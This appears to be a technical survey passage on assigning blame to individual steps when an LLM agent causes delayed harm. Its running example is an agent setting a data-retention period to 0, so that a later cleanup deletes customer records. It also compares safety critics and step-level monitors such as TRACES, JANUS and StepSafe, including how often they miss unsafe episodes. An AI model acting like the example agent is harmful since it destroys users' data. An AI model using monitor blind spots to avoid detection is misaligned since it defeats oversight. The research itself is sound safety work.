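Approximate matching can cause the same problem. In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) treat two observations as the same state if their text is at least 95% similar, and warn that this can group distinct situations. For example, two printouts of a long configuration file would pass the test if they differed only in whether the retention period was 30 or 0.

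Exact matching has the opposite weakness, because timestamps and process numbers make almost every state of a real server unique. Developers could instead compare a fingerprint of selected files and settings, but they would have to know in advance which ones matter.

SALT (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a state as the agent's most recent actions and observations, three of each by default. It merges a group of episodes into a graph with states as nodes and actions as edges. When several episodes contain the same action with the same state before and after it, SALT gives that action the average of those episodes' GRPO scores. Other actions keep the score of their episode.

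In the retention example, each of the three edits gets −0.962, the average of −1.732, −1.732 and +0.577. The commands at steps 7, 8 and 9 also get −0.962 because the edit is still among the last three actions. From step 10 on, the edited and unedited episodes look alike, so the scores of shared commands average to zero.

The cleanup's score depends on what the script prints. If it prints nothing, all six cleanups merge and each gets −0.192. If it reports how many records it deleted, the two harmful cleanups get −1.732 each, which is more blame than the edit gets. So SALT tends to assign blame to the step where the harm becomes visible.

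GraphGPO, by Cheng and others, also builds a graph of shared states. According to *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), GraphGPO rewards an action for reducing the shortest-path distance to the goal. A version for harm could measure the distance to the nearest harmful state, but it would ignore how likely the agent is to go there. It would blame the edit equally whether the agent ran the cleanup in 99% of episodes or in 1%.

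### How often states recur

In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Feng and colleagues found that more than 65% of the distinct states in a group of eight episodes occurred at least twice. Early in training, more than 20% of the states occurred ten times or more, because the agent issued invalid commands or moved in loops. By update 140, most states occurred six to eight times, which suggests that the eight episodes followed nearly the same route.

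If all eight episodes take the same action in a state, there is no alternative to compare it with. A habitual mistake would therefore get no step score, even in a state that every episode reaches.

Episodes on a server may also separate quickly. Suppose the agent chooses its most common action with probability 0.95 at each step, and any other choice permanently takes it off the common path. After 30 steps, 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of the episodes are still on that path, which is fewer than two of the eight. States recur more often if different routes lead back to them, as in a house with a few rooms or an online shop with a few pages.

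When no state recurs, GiGPO's step scores are all zero and only GRPO's scores remain. Feng and colleagues present this as a lower bound on performance. The method would therefore not help with credit assignment in such episodes.

### The hindsight ratio

Harutyunyan and others introduced hindsight credit assignment in 2019 as another way to learn from finished episodes. The method compares how likely the agent was to choose an action in a given state with how likely it is to have chosen that action, given what happened later. If an action is much more common in episodes that ended in harm than in all episodes that passed through the same state, it may have contributed to the harm.

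Let $z$ be the final reward and $h(a\mid s,z)$ the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the episode ended with $z$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(z\mid s,a)}{P(z\mid s)}$$

The left side is the hindsight ratio. The right side is the factor by which the action changed the probability of the outcome. In the retention example, every harmed episode contains the edit, so the edit's hindsight probability is 1. The policy makes the edit with probability 3/8, so the ratio is 1/0.375 = 2.67. The edit raises the probability of harm from 0.281 to 0.75, which is the same ratio.

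The advantage follows in two lines:

$$A(s,a)=\sum_z z\,\big[P(z\mid s,a)-P(z\mid s)\big]$$

$$=\sum_z P(z\mid s,a)\left(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,z)}\right)z$$

The second line is an average over the outcomes that can follow the action, so the developers can score the action in any one episode by multiplying the bracketed term by the final reward.

| Action | Policy probability | Probability given harm | Hindsight ratio | Score in a harmed episode | Average score |
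|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at step 6 | 0.375 | 1 | 2.67 | −0.625 | −0.469 |
| Cleanup after the edit | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Irrelevant command | any | the same | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The edit scores −0.625 in harmed episodes and 0 in safe ones. Since 75% of the episodes with the edit end in harm, its average score over them is −0.469, which equals its advantage.

This estimate is less noisy than the final reward minus the average reward, which would give the edit −0.719 in harmed episodes and +0.281 in safe ones. Both methods give the edit an average of −0.469, but the hindsight estimate reduces the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.271. The larger gain is at the irrelevant steps, which score exactly zero in every episode.

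However, the second line of the derivation is valid only if every outcome possible from the state can also follow the action. Leaving the setting at 30 makes the loss impossible, so the formula scores it 0, although its true advantage is +0.281. As a result, the average update discourages the edit only 5/8 as strongly as it should, and the cleanup after an edit only 1/4 as strongly as it should. The missing share of each update equals the action's own probability, so the shortfall is largest for actions the agent takes most often.

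Another form of the result avoids this problem by averaging over all episodes that pass through the state, including those with other actions:

$$A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{h(a\mid s,Z)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1\right)Z\;\middle|\;s\right]$$

This gives 0.281 × (2.67 − 1) × (−1) = −0.469 for the edit and 0.281 × (0 − 1) × (−1) = +0.281 for leaving the setting alone.

The original method conditions on later states of the environment, and too much detail in those states can make the ratio useless. If the final state includes the server's command history, it reveals every command, so each one has a hindsight probability of 1. A harmless command with a policy probability of 3/8 then gets a ratio of 2.67, the same as the edit's. The estimate is still right on average, but it loses its advantage of lower noise. Chakrabarti and Indurthi explain that COCOA, a later method by Meulemans and others,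 addresses this by estimating an action's counterfactual contribution to the reward, or to a description of the outcome that keeps only what matters for the reward.

### HCAPO

Harutyunyan's method requires a separate model to estimate the hindsight probability. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own language model instead. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

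1. Run a group of episodes and compute the usual GRPO scores.
2. Insert the successful final outcome into the prompt at each step and compute the probability of each token that the agent wrote there. The model generates nothing new.
3. Average the log-probabilities over the tokens of the action, divide by a temperature of 5, and take the exponential. This gives a hindsight score between 0 and 1 for each action.
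4. Divide the score by the average score of all steps in the same episode, and limit the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
5. Multiply this weight by the discounted final reward, then standardize the products within the group.
6. Set negative results to zero in successful episodes, and add what remains to the GRPO score.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO reached a success rate of 73.8% in WebShop, compared with 66.1% for GRPO, and 91.4% in ALFWorld, compared with 77.6%. The scoring takes only 8.3% of the training time because the model reads existing text. A smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 72.8% when the hindsight scores had a weight of 0 to 79.7% at a weight of 0.2, 84.4% at 0.5 and 87.0% at 1.

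Tan and colleagues took these GRPO success rates from Feng and colleagues' paper. They list only the GiGPO version that divides by the standard deviation, which scored 72.8% on WebShop. The version with $F=1$ scored 75.2%, slightly more than HCAPO.

The fourth step departs from the theory. The hindsight ratio divides an action's probability given the outcome by its probability without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO instead divides the action's probability given the outcome by the average for other actions in the episode. If the hindsight scores were perfect, both the edit and the cleanup would score 1 in a harmed maintenance episode. The other 38 steps would also score close to 1 if they were routine commands that the agent always issues. All 40 steps would then have a weight of about 1, and the difference between 2.67, 1.33 and 1 would disappear.

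### What conditioning on harm would require

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a success earned a positive reward and a failure earned 0. Any weight multiplied by 0 is 0, so every step of a failed run has a hindsight value of 0. Chakrabarti and Indurthi point out the same property in their own method. Standardization may turn the zeros into negative scores, but these still don't depend on what the agent did at each step. HCAPO therefore divides credit among the steps of a successful run but can't single out a mistake in a failed one.

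A version that assigns blame would need a nonzero penalty for harm, such as the −1 in the retention example, and a prompt that contains the harmful outcome. That prompt would be difficult to word. Chakrabarti and Indurthi tell the model that its task is to reach the final observation, so for a delayed harm, the prompt would have to say that the task was to make customer records disappear.

An agent with that goal would behave differently from one that lost the records by accident. It might delete them with a single command, which could make the edit look less likely in hindsight even though every harmed episode contains it. A model trained to refuse harmful requests might also give a low probability to any action. An alternative is to tell the model that the records were missing at the end of the episode and ask what the agent did next, but none of the experiments tested this.

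The sixth step would also need to change, because an agent can finish the maintenance job and destroy the records in the same run. If "successful" refers to the job, HCAPO would erase the negative scores that identify the edit, so the developers would have to apply the rule only to runs without harm.

The model may also undervalue early steps. Tan and colleagues observed in ALFWorld that the model easily identified the final cleaning action as useful but sometimes gave low scores to preparations, such as walking to a place or opening a container. Similarly, the model might identify the cleanup as the cause of the loss and miss the edit. Tan and colleagues averaged each step's value with the next step's, which raised success in ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%. This moves credit back by only one step, but the edit came 25 steps before the cleanup.

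### GraphHCA and RELACE

Two later methods estimate the missing part of HCAPO's ratio in different ways. GraphHCA, by Zhu and colleagues, avoids scoring actions with a language model. If each action has a certain result and the chance of success depends only on the current state, the hindsight ratio for success simplifies to

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

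where $\Phi$ is the probability of eventual success and $s'$ is the state after the action. GraphHCA merges identical states across the group and estimates $\Phi$ by working backwards from the final outcomes, with a discount of 0.95 per step. An action's credit is the change in the logarithm of $\Phi$, with a floor of 0.01 so that the logarithm stays finite. GraphHCA standardizes the credit among all actions from the same state and adds the result to the GRPO score.

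In the retention example, the developers could count an episode as successful if it ends with the records intact. If states include the retention setting, all three edits get a step score of −1.29, and leaving the setting alone gets +0.77. The cleanup gets −0.71 after an edit and 0 otherwise. Commands that the agent issues in the same state in every episode get exactly 0. In the episode without loss, the edit's total score becomes 0.58 − 1.29 = −0.71, so GraphHCA penalizes the edit even though the records survived.

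The standardization matters here. Before it, the edit's credit is ln(0.25/0.719) = −1.06 and the cleanup's is ln(0.01/0.25) = −3.22. The cleanup gets more blame because it reduces the chance of success to zero, and how much more depends on the arbitrary floor of 0.01. If the developers tracked the probability of harm instead, the edit would get 0.98 and the cleanup 0.29, which would reverse the ranking.

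GraphHCA is also more vulnerable than GiGPO to incorrect matching. If the visible text omits the retention setting, the edited and unedited episodes merge again in the graph a few steps after the edit. Both choices at step 6 then lead to the same place, so the edit gets no step score no matter how many episodes the developers collect. GiGPO would still penalize the edit because it uses each episode's own final reward.

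Chakrabarti and Indurthi's RELACE still uses the language model, computing the probability of each action with and without the final outcome in the prompt. It takes the ratio of the two probabilities, scales it by the average ratio in the episode, and limits it to between 0.8 and 1.2. It then multiplies this ratio by the discounted reward and compares the results among episodes that visited the same state. Unlike HCAPO, it also uses the observed outcomes of failed runs.

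RELACE averages probabilities per token, which makes the differences between actions much smaller. If the edit has 20 tokens, its ratio of 2.67 becomes 2.67^(1/20) = 1.05, and the cleanup's 1.33 becomes 1.01. The discount is also very steep for delayed harms. At 0.6 per step, a penalty at step 40 shrinks to about 3 hundred-millionths of its original size when discounted back to step 6. Dividing by the standard deviation can restore the scale, but only if the small constant RELACE adds to the denominator is smaller still.

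The published results for the 7-billion-parameter model look like steady progress, until one compares the GRPO results in the same papers.

| Method | ALFWorld | GRPO in the same paper | WebShop | GRPO in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 77.6% | 72.8% | 66.1% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| GraphHCA | 96.9% | 73.4% | 82.4% | 75.4% |
| RELACE | 97.7% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 75.0% |

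HCAPO's 73.8% in WebShop is lower than GRPO's result in either of the later papers. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO's success rate in WebShop ranges from 56.8% in Feng and colleagues' paper to 72.2% in Li and colleagues'. Differences in training set-up can therefore matter as much as the method of assigning credit. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GraphHCA beat GiGPO by 3.1 percentage points in ALFWorld but by only 0.4 in WebShop, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

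Comparisons within a single paper are more informative. On WebShop with the smaller model, Chakrabarti and Indurthi report 75.8% for weights based only on the probability given the outcome, and 79.4% for RELACE. This supports the theory that an action's original probability belongs in the ratio. GiGPO scored 73.8%, but it used a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.6, so hindsight alone may not explain the difference from GiGPO.

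The test closest to a delayed harm is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner can't come out, and the agent receives no signal until the episode ends. On 6 × 6 boards, GraphHCA solved 84.0% of the puzzles, compared with 71.1% for GRPO, 79.0% for GiGPO and 81.6% for GraphGPO. Each state shows the whole board, so a bad push is always visible afterwards, unlike a changed retention setting, which usually isn't.

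### Rare harms and misleading correlations

With replay, developers can investigate a single harmed episode as often as they like. Methods that use only existing episodes need several harmed ones. With only two, an unrelated command that appears in both has an estimated hindsight probability of 1, the same as the edit. If the agent issues a command with probability 3/8, the chance that it appears in every harmed episode falls from 14% with two harmed episodes to 0.7% with five. But if harm occurs in 1% of episodes, developers need about 500 episodes to collect five harmed ones. Even with five, if there are 20 such commands, the chance that at least one appears in all five is 14%.

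Episodes from earlier in training add data, but they come from a different policy. Suppose training has reduced the edit's probability from 3/8 to 1/8. Its true hindsight ratio is now 8, while the old episodes still give 2.67. The harm probability after the edit is still 0.75 if the agent's later behaviour hasn't changed, so reusing that probability is safer than reusing the ratio. Another approach is to trust small samples less. ECPO, a method Chakrabarti and Indurthi mention, shrinks the estimates for actions that occur only a few times.

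More data doesn't remove correlations that come from an incomplete state. Suppose that at step 20 the agent checks disk usage in 80% of episodes with the edit, to see whether it freed any space, and in 20% of episodes without it. The check only reads information, so it can't affect the records. If the developers match episodes on text that doesn't show the edit, the check has a probability of 0.80 in harmed episodes and 0.425 overall. Its hindsight ratio is then 1.88, higher than the cleanup's 1.33, however many episodes they collect.

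Matching on everything the agent had read would bring the check's ratio to 1, because the edit would be part of the state. The same condition lets one identify a cause from text logs without a restored sandbox, but it leaves few matches in long episodes. Chakrabarti and Indurthi therefore describe their weights as measures of relevance in hindsight and do not claim that they measure causes.

Developers could still use such estimates to choose which steps to replay. In this example, the edit and the disk check would both look suspicious. Running twenty continuations from just before each of these steps and twenty from just after would take 2,200 agent steps, compared with 16,400 to do the same throughout the episode. The continuations would show a rise in the probability of harm at the edit and, apart from sampling error, none at the check.

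## Training a model to predict risk at each step

With replay, developers must run new continuations for every step they examine. A safety critic is a model trained on many episodes to estimate the probability of harm from the transcript alone. It can score all 40 steps of a new maintenance episode without running the agent again. Whether the edit is penalized then depends on whether the critic recognizes it as dangerous.

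### How a safety critic learns

Let $\hat p(h_t)$ be the critic's estimate, just before step $t$, of the probability that the episode ends in harm, where $h_t$ is the transcript so far. The simplest way to train the critic is regression on outcomes. The developers collect transcripts up to various steps, set $Y=1$ if harm followed and $Y=0$ if it didn't, and minimize the cross-entropy loss

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[Y\log\hat p(h_t)+(1-Y)\log(1-\hat p(h_t))\big]$$

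The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share of such transcripts that end in harm, which is 0.281 before step 6 and 0.75 just after the edit. A finished episode gives all its steps the same label. Continuations from restored states give more reliable labels but take more computation.

Temporal-difference learning instead uses the critic's own next prediction as the target:

$$y_t=\begin{cases}Y & \text{if } t=T\\ \hat p_{\text{old}}(h_{t+1}) & \text{if } t<T\end{cases}\qquad L=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(h_t)-y_t)^2\big]$$

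Here $\hat p_{\text{old}}$ is a copy of the critic that the developers update only occasionally to keep the targets stable. The critic first learns to predict harm from the last steps, then from the steps before those, and so on back to the edit. The targets are less noisy than single outcomes because each target draws on many earlier episodes.

This method works only if the higher risk prediction passes back through every step between the cleanup and the edit. Suppose the critic reads only the last few steps of the transcript, so that at step 20 it predicts 0.281 whether or not the agent made the edit. That prediction becomes the target for the steps before it, and the edit gets no blame. Regression on outcomes would still predict 0.75 just after the edit, while the edit is visible. But the prediction would fall back to 0.281 when the edit dropped out of view, and a harmless step would get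 credit for reducing the risk by 0.469.

A critic can also take the proposed action as an input. Subtracting its estimate before the action, $\hat p(h_t)$, from its estimate for the action, $\hat q(h_t,a_t)$, then gives a penalty that doesn't depend on chance in the environment's response. The restart command from the earlier example would get a penalty of 0.1 whether or not it corrupted the table.

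### From predictions to step penalties

The estimated risk increment of step $t$ is the difference between successive predictions, $\hat\Delta_t=\hat p(h_{t+1})-\hat p(h_t)$, and its negative can serve as the step's advantage. If the developers replace the prediction after the last step with the actual outcome $Y$, the estimated increments, like the true ones, add up to $Y$ minus the first prediction. Prediction errors in the middle of the episode therefore change how much of the total is assigned to each step, but not the total itself.

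Return decomposition applies the same idea to rewards in general. The best-known method is RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and others introduced in 2019. It trains a recurrent network to read a sequence one step at a time and predict the final reward, then turns changes in the prediction into rewards for individual steps. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) describes this as redistributing a delayed return into a denser signal.

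Developers can use the increments in two ways, and generalized advantage estimation covers both with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat A_t=-\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\lambda^k\,\hat\Delta_{t+k}$$

With $\lambda=0$, each action gets only its own increment. With $\lambda=1$, it also gets all later increments, and the total is $Y-\hat p(h_t)$. The critic then serves only as a baseline, so its errors can't bias the average update, but irrelevant steps get noisy penalties again. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces that noise but makes the result depend more on the critic.

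A related theorem shows when developers can add step rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds for rewards of the form

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state. Without a discount, these rewards add up to $\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$ over an episode. If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, the sum is $-\Phi(s_1)$, which the agent's actions can't influence. Every policy's average reward therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

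Setting $\Phi=-\hat p$ gives exactly the negative risk increments, but the condition on the final potential is easy to break. If the developers keep the penalty of −1 and also let the potential end at −1 after a harm, the agent loses 2 instead of 1 for each data loss. They can avoid this by either keeping the penalty and setting the final potential to 0, or dropping the penalty and setting the final potential by the actual outcome (−1 after a harm, 0 otherwise). Dropping the penalty but keeping the critic's final prediction would be worse, because the agent could then earn reward by ending in a state that the critic wrongly predicts is safe.

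The theorem applies when training credits each action with all later rewards, so it doesn't protect against a bad critic when each action is credited only with its own increment.

### A critic that misses the edit

Suppose the critic scores the change to the retention setting as routine, so its prediction stays at 0.281 until the agent runs or skips the cleanup. The prediction then rises to 1 if the script reports that it deleted current records, and falls to 0 otherwise. The table compares the true risk increments with the critic's.

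| Episodes | Step 6, true | Step 6, critic | Cleanup run or skipped, true | Cleanup run or skipped, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with edit and cleanup | +0.469 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.719 |
| 1 with edit, no cleanup | +0.469 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.281 |
| 4 with cleanup only | −0.281 | 0 | 0 | −0.281 |
| 1 with neither | −0.281 | 0 | 0 | −0.281 |

The totals for each episode are correct, but in the harmed episodes all the blame falls on step 31. With $\lambda=0$, the edit gets no penalty. The average update at step 31 is still right, because running the cleanup after an edit scores 1 point worse than skipping it. The agent therefore learns to skip the cleanup after an edit, but it doesn't learn to leave the setting alone, so the records will still disappear if a nightly job runs the same script.

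A higher $\lambda$ passes some of the blame back to earlier steps. With $\lambda=0.95$, the edit gets −0.199, which is 28% (0.95²⁵) of the cleanup's penalty. However, as with discounting, the harmless command at step 30 gets more blame than the edit, at −0.683, or 95% of the penalty.

The critic in this example is perfectly calibrated, so 28.1% of the states it scores at 0.281 end in harm. A calibration test would therefore not reveal the error. A better test is to show the critic two transcripts that differ only in whether the agent set the retention period to 0 or left it at 30. If both get the same score, the critic has missed the edit.

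### Learning from labels on whole episodes

Several methods from robotics research learn the risk of each step from labels marking only whether a whole episode, or part of one, was safe. The researchers tested these methods on control tasks with simulated robots and vehicles, not on language-model agents. They measured rule violations, such as exceeding a speed limit, which are only a stand-in for delayed harm.

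In Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, an evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. A neural network estimates $p(s,a)$, the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ is safe. The probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of these numbers, which shrinks toward 0 in long segments and makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore use a simpler loss, with $y=1$ for a safe segment and $y=0$ for an unsafe one:

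$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\sum_t\log p(s_t,a_t)+(1-y)\sum_t\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

This amounts to copying the segment's label to every step. The best solution is

$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)}$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the pair of state and action occurs in safe and unsafe segments. A step gets a cost of 1 if $p^*$ is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

The method can learn per-step costs because it assumes that every state-action pair is inherently safe or unsafe. Safe pairs therefore occur in both safe and unsafe segments, but unsafe pairs occur only in unsafe ones. The method's main error is to assign a cost to a safe pair that occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Chirra and colleagues show that this error is guaranteed to disappear only when each segment is a single step.

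In the retention example, the edit occurs in two harmed episodes and one safe one, so $p^*$ is 1/3 and the edit gets a penalty. But if the state includes the retention setting, every step between the edit and the cleanup has the same $p^*$ of 1/3, so 24 harmless steps also get a penalty. And if the agent ran the cleanup in only 40% of episodes, the edit would count as safe.

In seven of the 11 benchmark tasks, the trained agents reached roughly 80% or more of the return of the best run that used the true costs. In a simulated walking task, the agent's average return was 2,783, compared with 2,947 for that best run, and the agent broke the rule in 0.05% of its steps. A script that knew the true costs provided the labels. It labelled every step in the four tasks with obstacles and in separate driving tests, so only the other seven benchmark tasks tested learning from whole episodes.

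#### A safety model with memory

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as a limit on the average speed over the last 50 steps. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, use a recurrent network that summarizes the earlier steps in a memory vector $m_t$. The network estimates the probability that step $t$ is safe given the current state, the action and this memory, and the log-probabilities add up to a prediction for the whole episode:

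$$\log P(\text{episode safe})=\sum_{t}\log P(\psi_t=1\mid s_t,m_t,a_t)$$

$\psi_t=1$ means that step $t$ is safe. The loss is the cross-entropy between the episode's predicted probability and its label. Low and Kumar assume that an episode is safe only if every step is safe, and that the judgments on different steps are independent once the memory is known. A very low probability of safety at one step therefore gives the whole episode a very low probability of being safe.

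They also train a critic that adds up the expected log-probabilities of later steps:

$$Q_\psi(s_t,m_t,a_t)=\log P(\psi_t=1\mid s_t,m_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\psi(s_{t+1},m_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

An early action can get a low value because it makes a later violation likely, even if the safety model rates the action itself as harmless.

The training data came from agents that learned without the safety rule, and a script labelled about 400,000 episodes per task. The safety model classified 97% to 99% of episodes correctly, and the agents trained with it learned to satisfy the rules while earning good returns. Results were worse in three tasks when the policy and the critic could not use the memory. Judging the cleanup in the retention example would require the same kind of memory.

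#### TraCeS

TraCeS starts from labels that say whether an agent has broken an unknown limit by a certain step. It represents the probability of no violation so far as a product of one factor per step, and turns each factor into a cost:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation by }t)=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\hat P_k^{\Delta},\qquad \tilde C_k=-\log \hat P_k^{\Delta}$$

A factor near 1 means the step adds little evidence of a violation. A recurrent network, trained with cross-entropy on the labels, estimates the factors. The method assumes that violations are irreversible, so the probability of no violation can never rise. The network is therefore designed to keep every factor at or below 1.

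The policy then must keep its average total cost below $-\log d$, where $d$ is the required share of acceptable episodes. If 90% of episodes must be acceptable, the limit is 0.105. If the estimates are accurate, staying below the limit guarantees the required share, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms.

In the eight tasks that Low and colleagues report in detail, TraCeS kept the average true cost below the limit of 25. A simpler method that also knew neither the costs nor the limit exceeded 25 in five of them. The simpler method used 6,000 or 12,000 labelled episodes per task, compared with 2,749 to 5,830 for TraCeS. TraCeS lost some return in exchange for this safety. On one running task its return was 2,373, compared with 3,008 for a method with access to the true costs.

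The costs that TraCeS learns usually peak near the step where the accumulated true cost passes the limit. If 26 equal violations push an episode over a limit of 25, TraCeS may assign most of the cost to the last one. This suggests that, for a delayed harm, it would tend to identify the executing step.

In the retention example, the episode with the edit but no cleanup ended safely, so its factors must multiply to about 1. No factor can exceed 1, so the edit's factor must be close to 1. The product is close to 0 in the harmed episodes, so the drop must come at the cleanup or later. A label at step 20 would support the same conclusion, because the records still exist then.

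If the label instead depends on whether the records survive the nightly job, every edited episode is unsafe. The drop could then come at the edit or at any later step, since the loss depends only on the product. Low and colleagues accept that their credits may not recover the true hidden costs. The restriction on the factors also prevents an agent from getting credit for restoring the setting. A critic that predicts eventual harm can give this credit because its estimate can fall.

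### Risk predictors for language-model agents

Most risk predictors for language-model agents are meant to raise an alarm before the agent does damage. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to TraCeS, trains a monitor that estimates after each step whether the whole episode will turn out unsafe. A separate language model reads the transcript, and the monitor compares that model's internal activations with a learned bank of recurring patterns. A recurrent network tracks how the match changes over time.

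The training data contain one safe or unsafe label per episode. In safe episodes, the loss pushes the risk score down at every step. In unsafe episodes, it pushes the score up weakly at early steps and more strongly at later ones. An extra term requires later steps to score higher than earlier ones.

The version with an 8-billion-parameter language model classified 85.5% of complete transcripts correctly on ATBench, the benchmark of agent transcripts. It raised an alarm before the end in 41.4% of the unsafe ones. When Li and colleagues copied each transcript's label to every step with full weight, early detection rose to 86.9%, but the precision of early alarms fell from 75.9% to 56.6%.

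Copying the label to every step is the same as regression on outcomes, which gives correct probabilities with enough data. About half the transcripts in ATBench are unsafe, so a correct probability near the start would be about 0.5, and many alarms would be false. The weaker early weights are a reasonable remedy for alarms but not for penalties. If unsafe episodes have weight $w$ at some step and the true harm probability is $p$, the loss is lowest at

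$$\hat p=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

With $w=0.1$ around step 6, the score would rise only from 0.04 to 0.23 at the edit. If the weight then grew to 1 by step 30, the score would climb to 0.75 over the next 24 harmless steps, so those steps would together get more blame than the edit.

#### JANUS

*JANUS* trains its monitor to summarise how the episode may continue, then use that summary to judge the risk. Training rewards a summary for resembling the actual continuation and for leading to a correct judgment. The training set has 75,180 examples from simulated episodes. GPT-5.5 labelled 34,100 as safe, 18,665 as unsafe and 22,415 as potentially unsafe.

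Early signs alone often don't give the monitor enough evidence. On three benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in an average of 28.0% of cases when the monitor could see only the first quarter of the episode, 17.5% when it could see half, and 7.2% when it could see all of it. Early warning was hardest on a benchmark of long computer tasks, where the rate was 84.2% without a monitor, 49.8% with a quarter of the episode visible, and 7.5% with all of it visible. The forecasting task helped, as training without it raised the average rate from 7.2% to 14.9%. Supplying a summary of the true continuation lowered the rate from 7.2% to 5.2%.

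#### StepSafe and other step-level guards

In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a guard model that decides before each action whether the agent may continue, should ask for clarification or must stop. A language model marks three landmarks in every unsafe training episode. The signal is the first step where the risk is visible, the boundary is the step that breaks the policy, and the last preventable step is the final chance to avoid the harm. The reward for each decision depends on these landmarks.

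In the retention example, the signal would be step 6. If no rule forbids the edit itself, the boundary and the last preventable step would both be step 31, which gives the following rewards:

| Steps | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 to 30 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 31 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Gu and colleagues compare each decision only with other decisions sampled after the same transcript, so a later mistake doesn't affect the comparison. Harmless steps far outnumber dangerous ones, so each kind gets half the total weight in training.

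They also tested other guards on the same five benchmarks. StepGuard learns to judge partial transcripts through reinforcement learning, and TS-Guard is the model from the ToolSafe project, which checks tool calls and gives the agent feedback.

| Guard | Unsafe episodes not stopped in time | Safe episodes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
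| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| TS-Guard | 39.4% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

The larger StepSafe model first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.3% of the 1,260 unsafe episodes that had at least one action before the harm. It missed 10.9% of these episodes and intervened earlier in the rest. These results measure how well the guards detect unsafe behaviour in recorded episodes.

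Gu and colleagues also compared credit-assignment methods for training the guard. Their method failed to stop 26.4% of unsafe episodes, compared with 31.5% for GRPO on whole episodes and 38.3% for GiGPO. However, it left only 70.1% of safe episodes alone, compared with 73.4% for GRPO and 79.7% for GiGPO. These methods assigned credit to the guard's decisions, so the comparison doesn't show which would best teach an agent to avoid harm.

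### From stopping an action to penalizing it

A guard's score measures how dangerous the situation is, but a penalty should measure how much the latest action changed the danger. In a harmed maintenance episode, a perfect StepSafe guard would intervene at any of the 26 steps from 6 to 31. If the developers penalized the agent at all of these steps, 24 harmless steps would get the same penalty as the edit and the cleanup. They should instead use the change in score from one step to the next, which requires each score to be a probability rather than a verdict such as "stop". They could take the probability that the guard assigns to each verdict and adjust it to match observed outcomes.

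The labels also need to change, because an "unsafe" label may mean that an agent broke a policy or followed a malicious instruction without causing damage. For the retention example, the label should come from the final check of the customer records. The developers also have to let training episodes continue in a sandbox after an alarm, because if a guard stops the agent, they can't tell whether harm would have followed.

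In training, repeated penalties from false alarms teach the agent to avoid a useful action altogether, whereas a guard that wrongly blocks an action delays one task. With the larger StepSafe model, about a quarter of safe episodes would contain at least one false alarm.

Li and colleagues tried a limited version of such training. They sampled several possible next actions after the same partial transcript, scored them with TRACES, and trained a small model to prefer the lower-risk ones. The judge, GPT-5.2, rated 18% of the trained model's actions unsafe, compared with 22% before training and 20% when another safety monitor supplied the scores. Comparing actions after the same transcript is sound because the danger that already existed is the same for each action. But nobody executed the actions, so the test measured judged risk, which is weak evidence about actual harm.

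### Rare harms and noisy scores

If harm occurs in 1% of episodes, a critic that always predicts 0 is right 99% of the time. Developers can give harmed episodes more weight, as Gu and colleagues do with dangerous steps, but the scores are then too high. If the share of harmed episodes is $r$ in reality and $r_0$ in the weighted training data, they can correct a score $\hat p$ with

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\cdot\frac{r/(1-r)}{r_0/(1-r_0)}$$

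With $r=0.01$ and $r_0=0.5$, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a harm probability of 0.083. The correction assumes that the harmed episodes in the training data resemble those the agent produces in use. This is doubtful if the training episodes are artificial.

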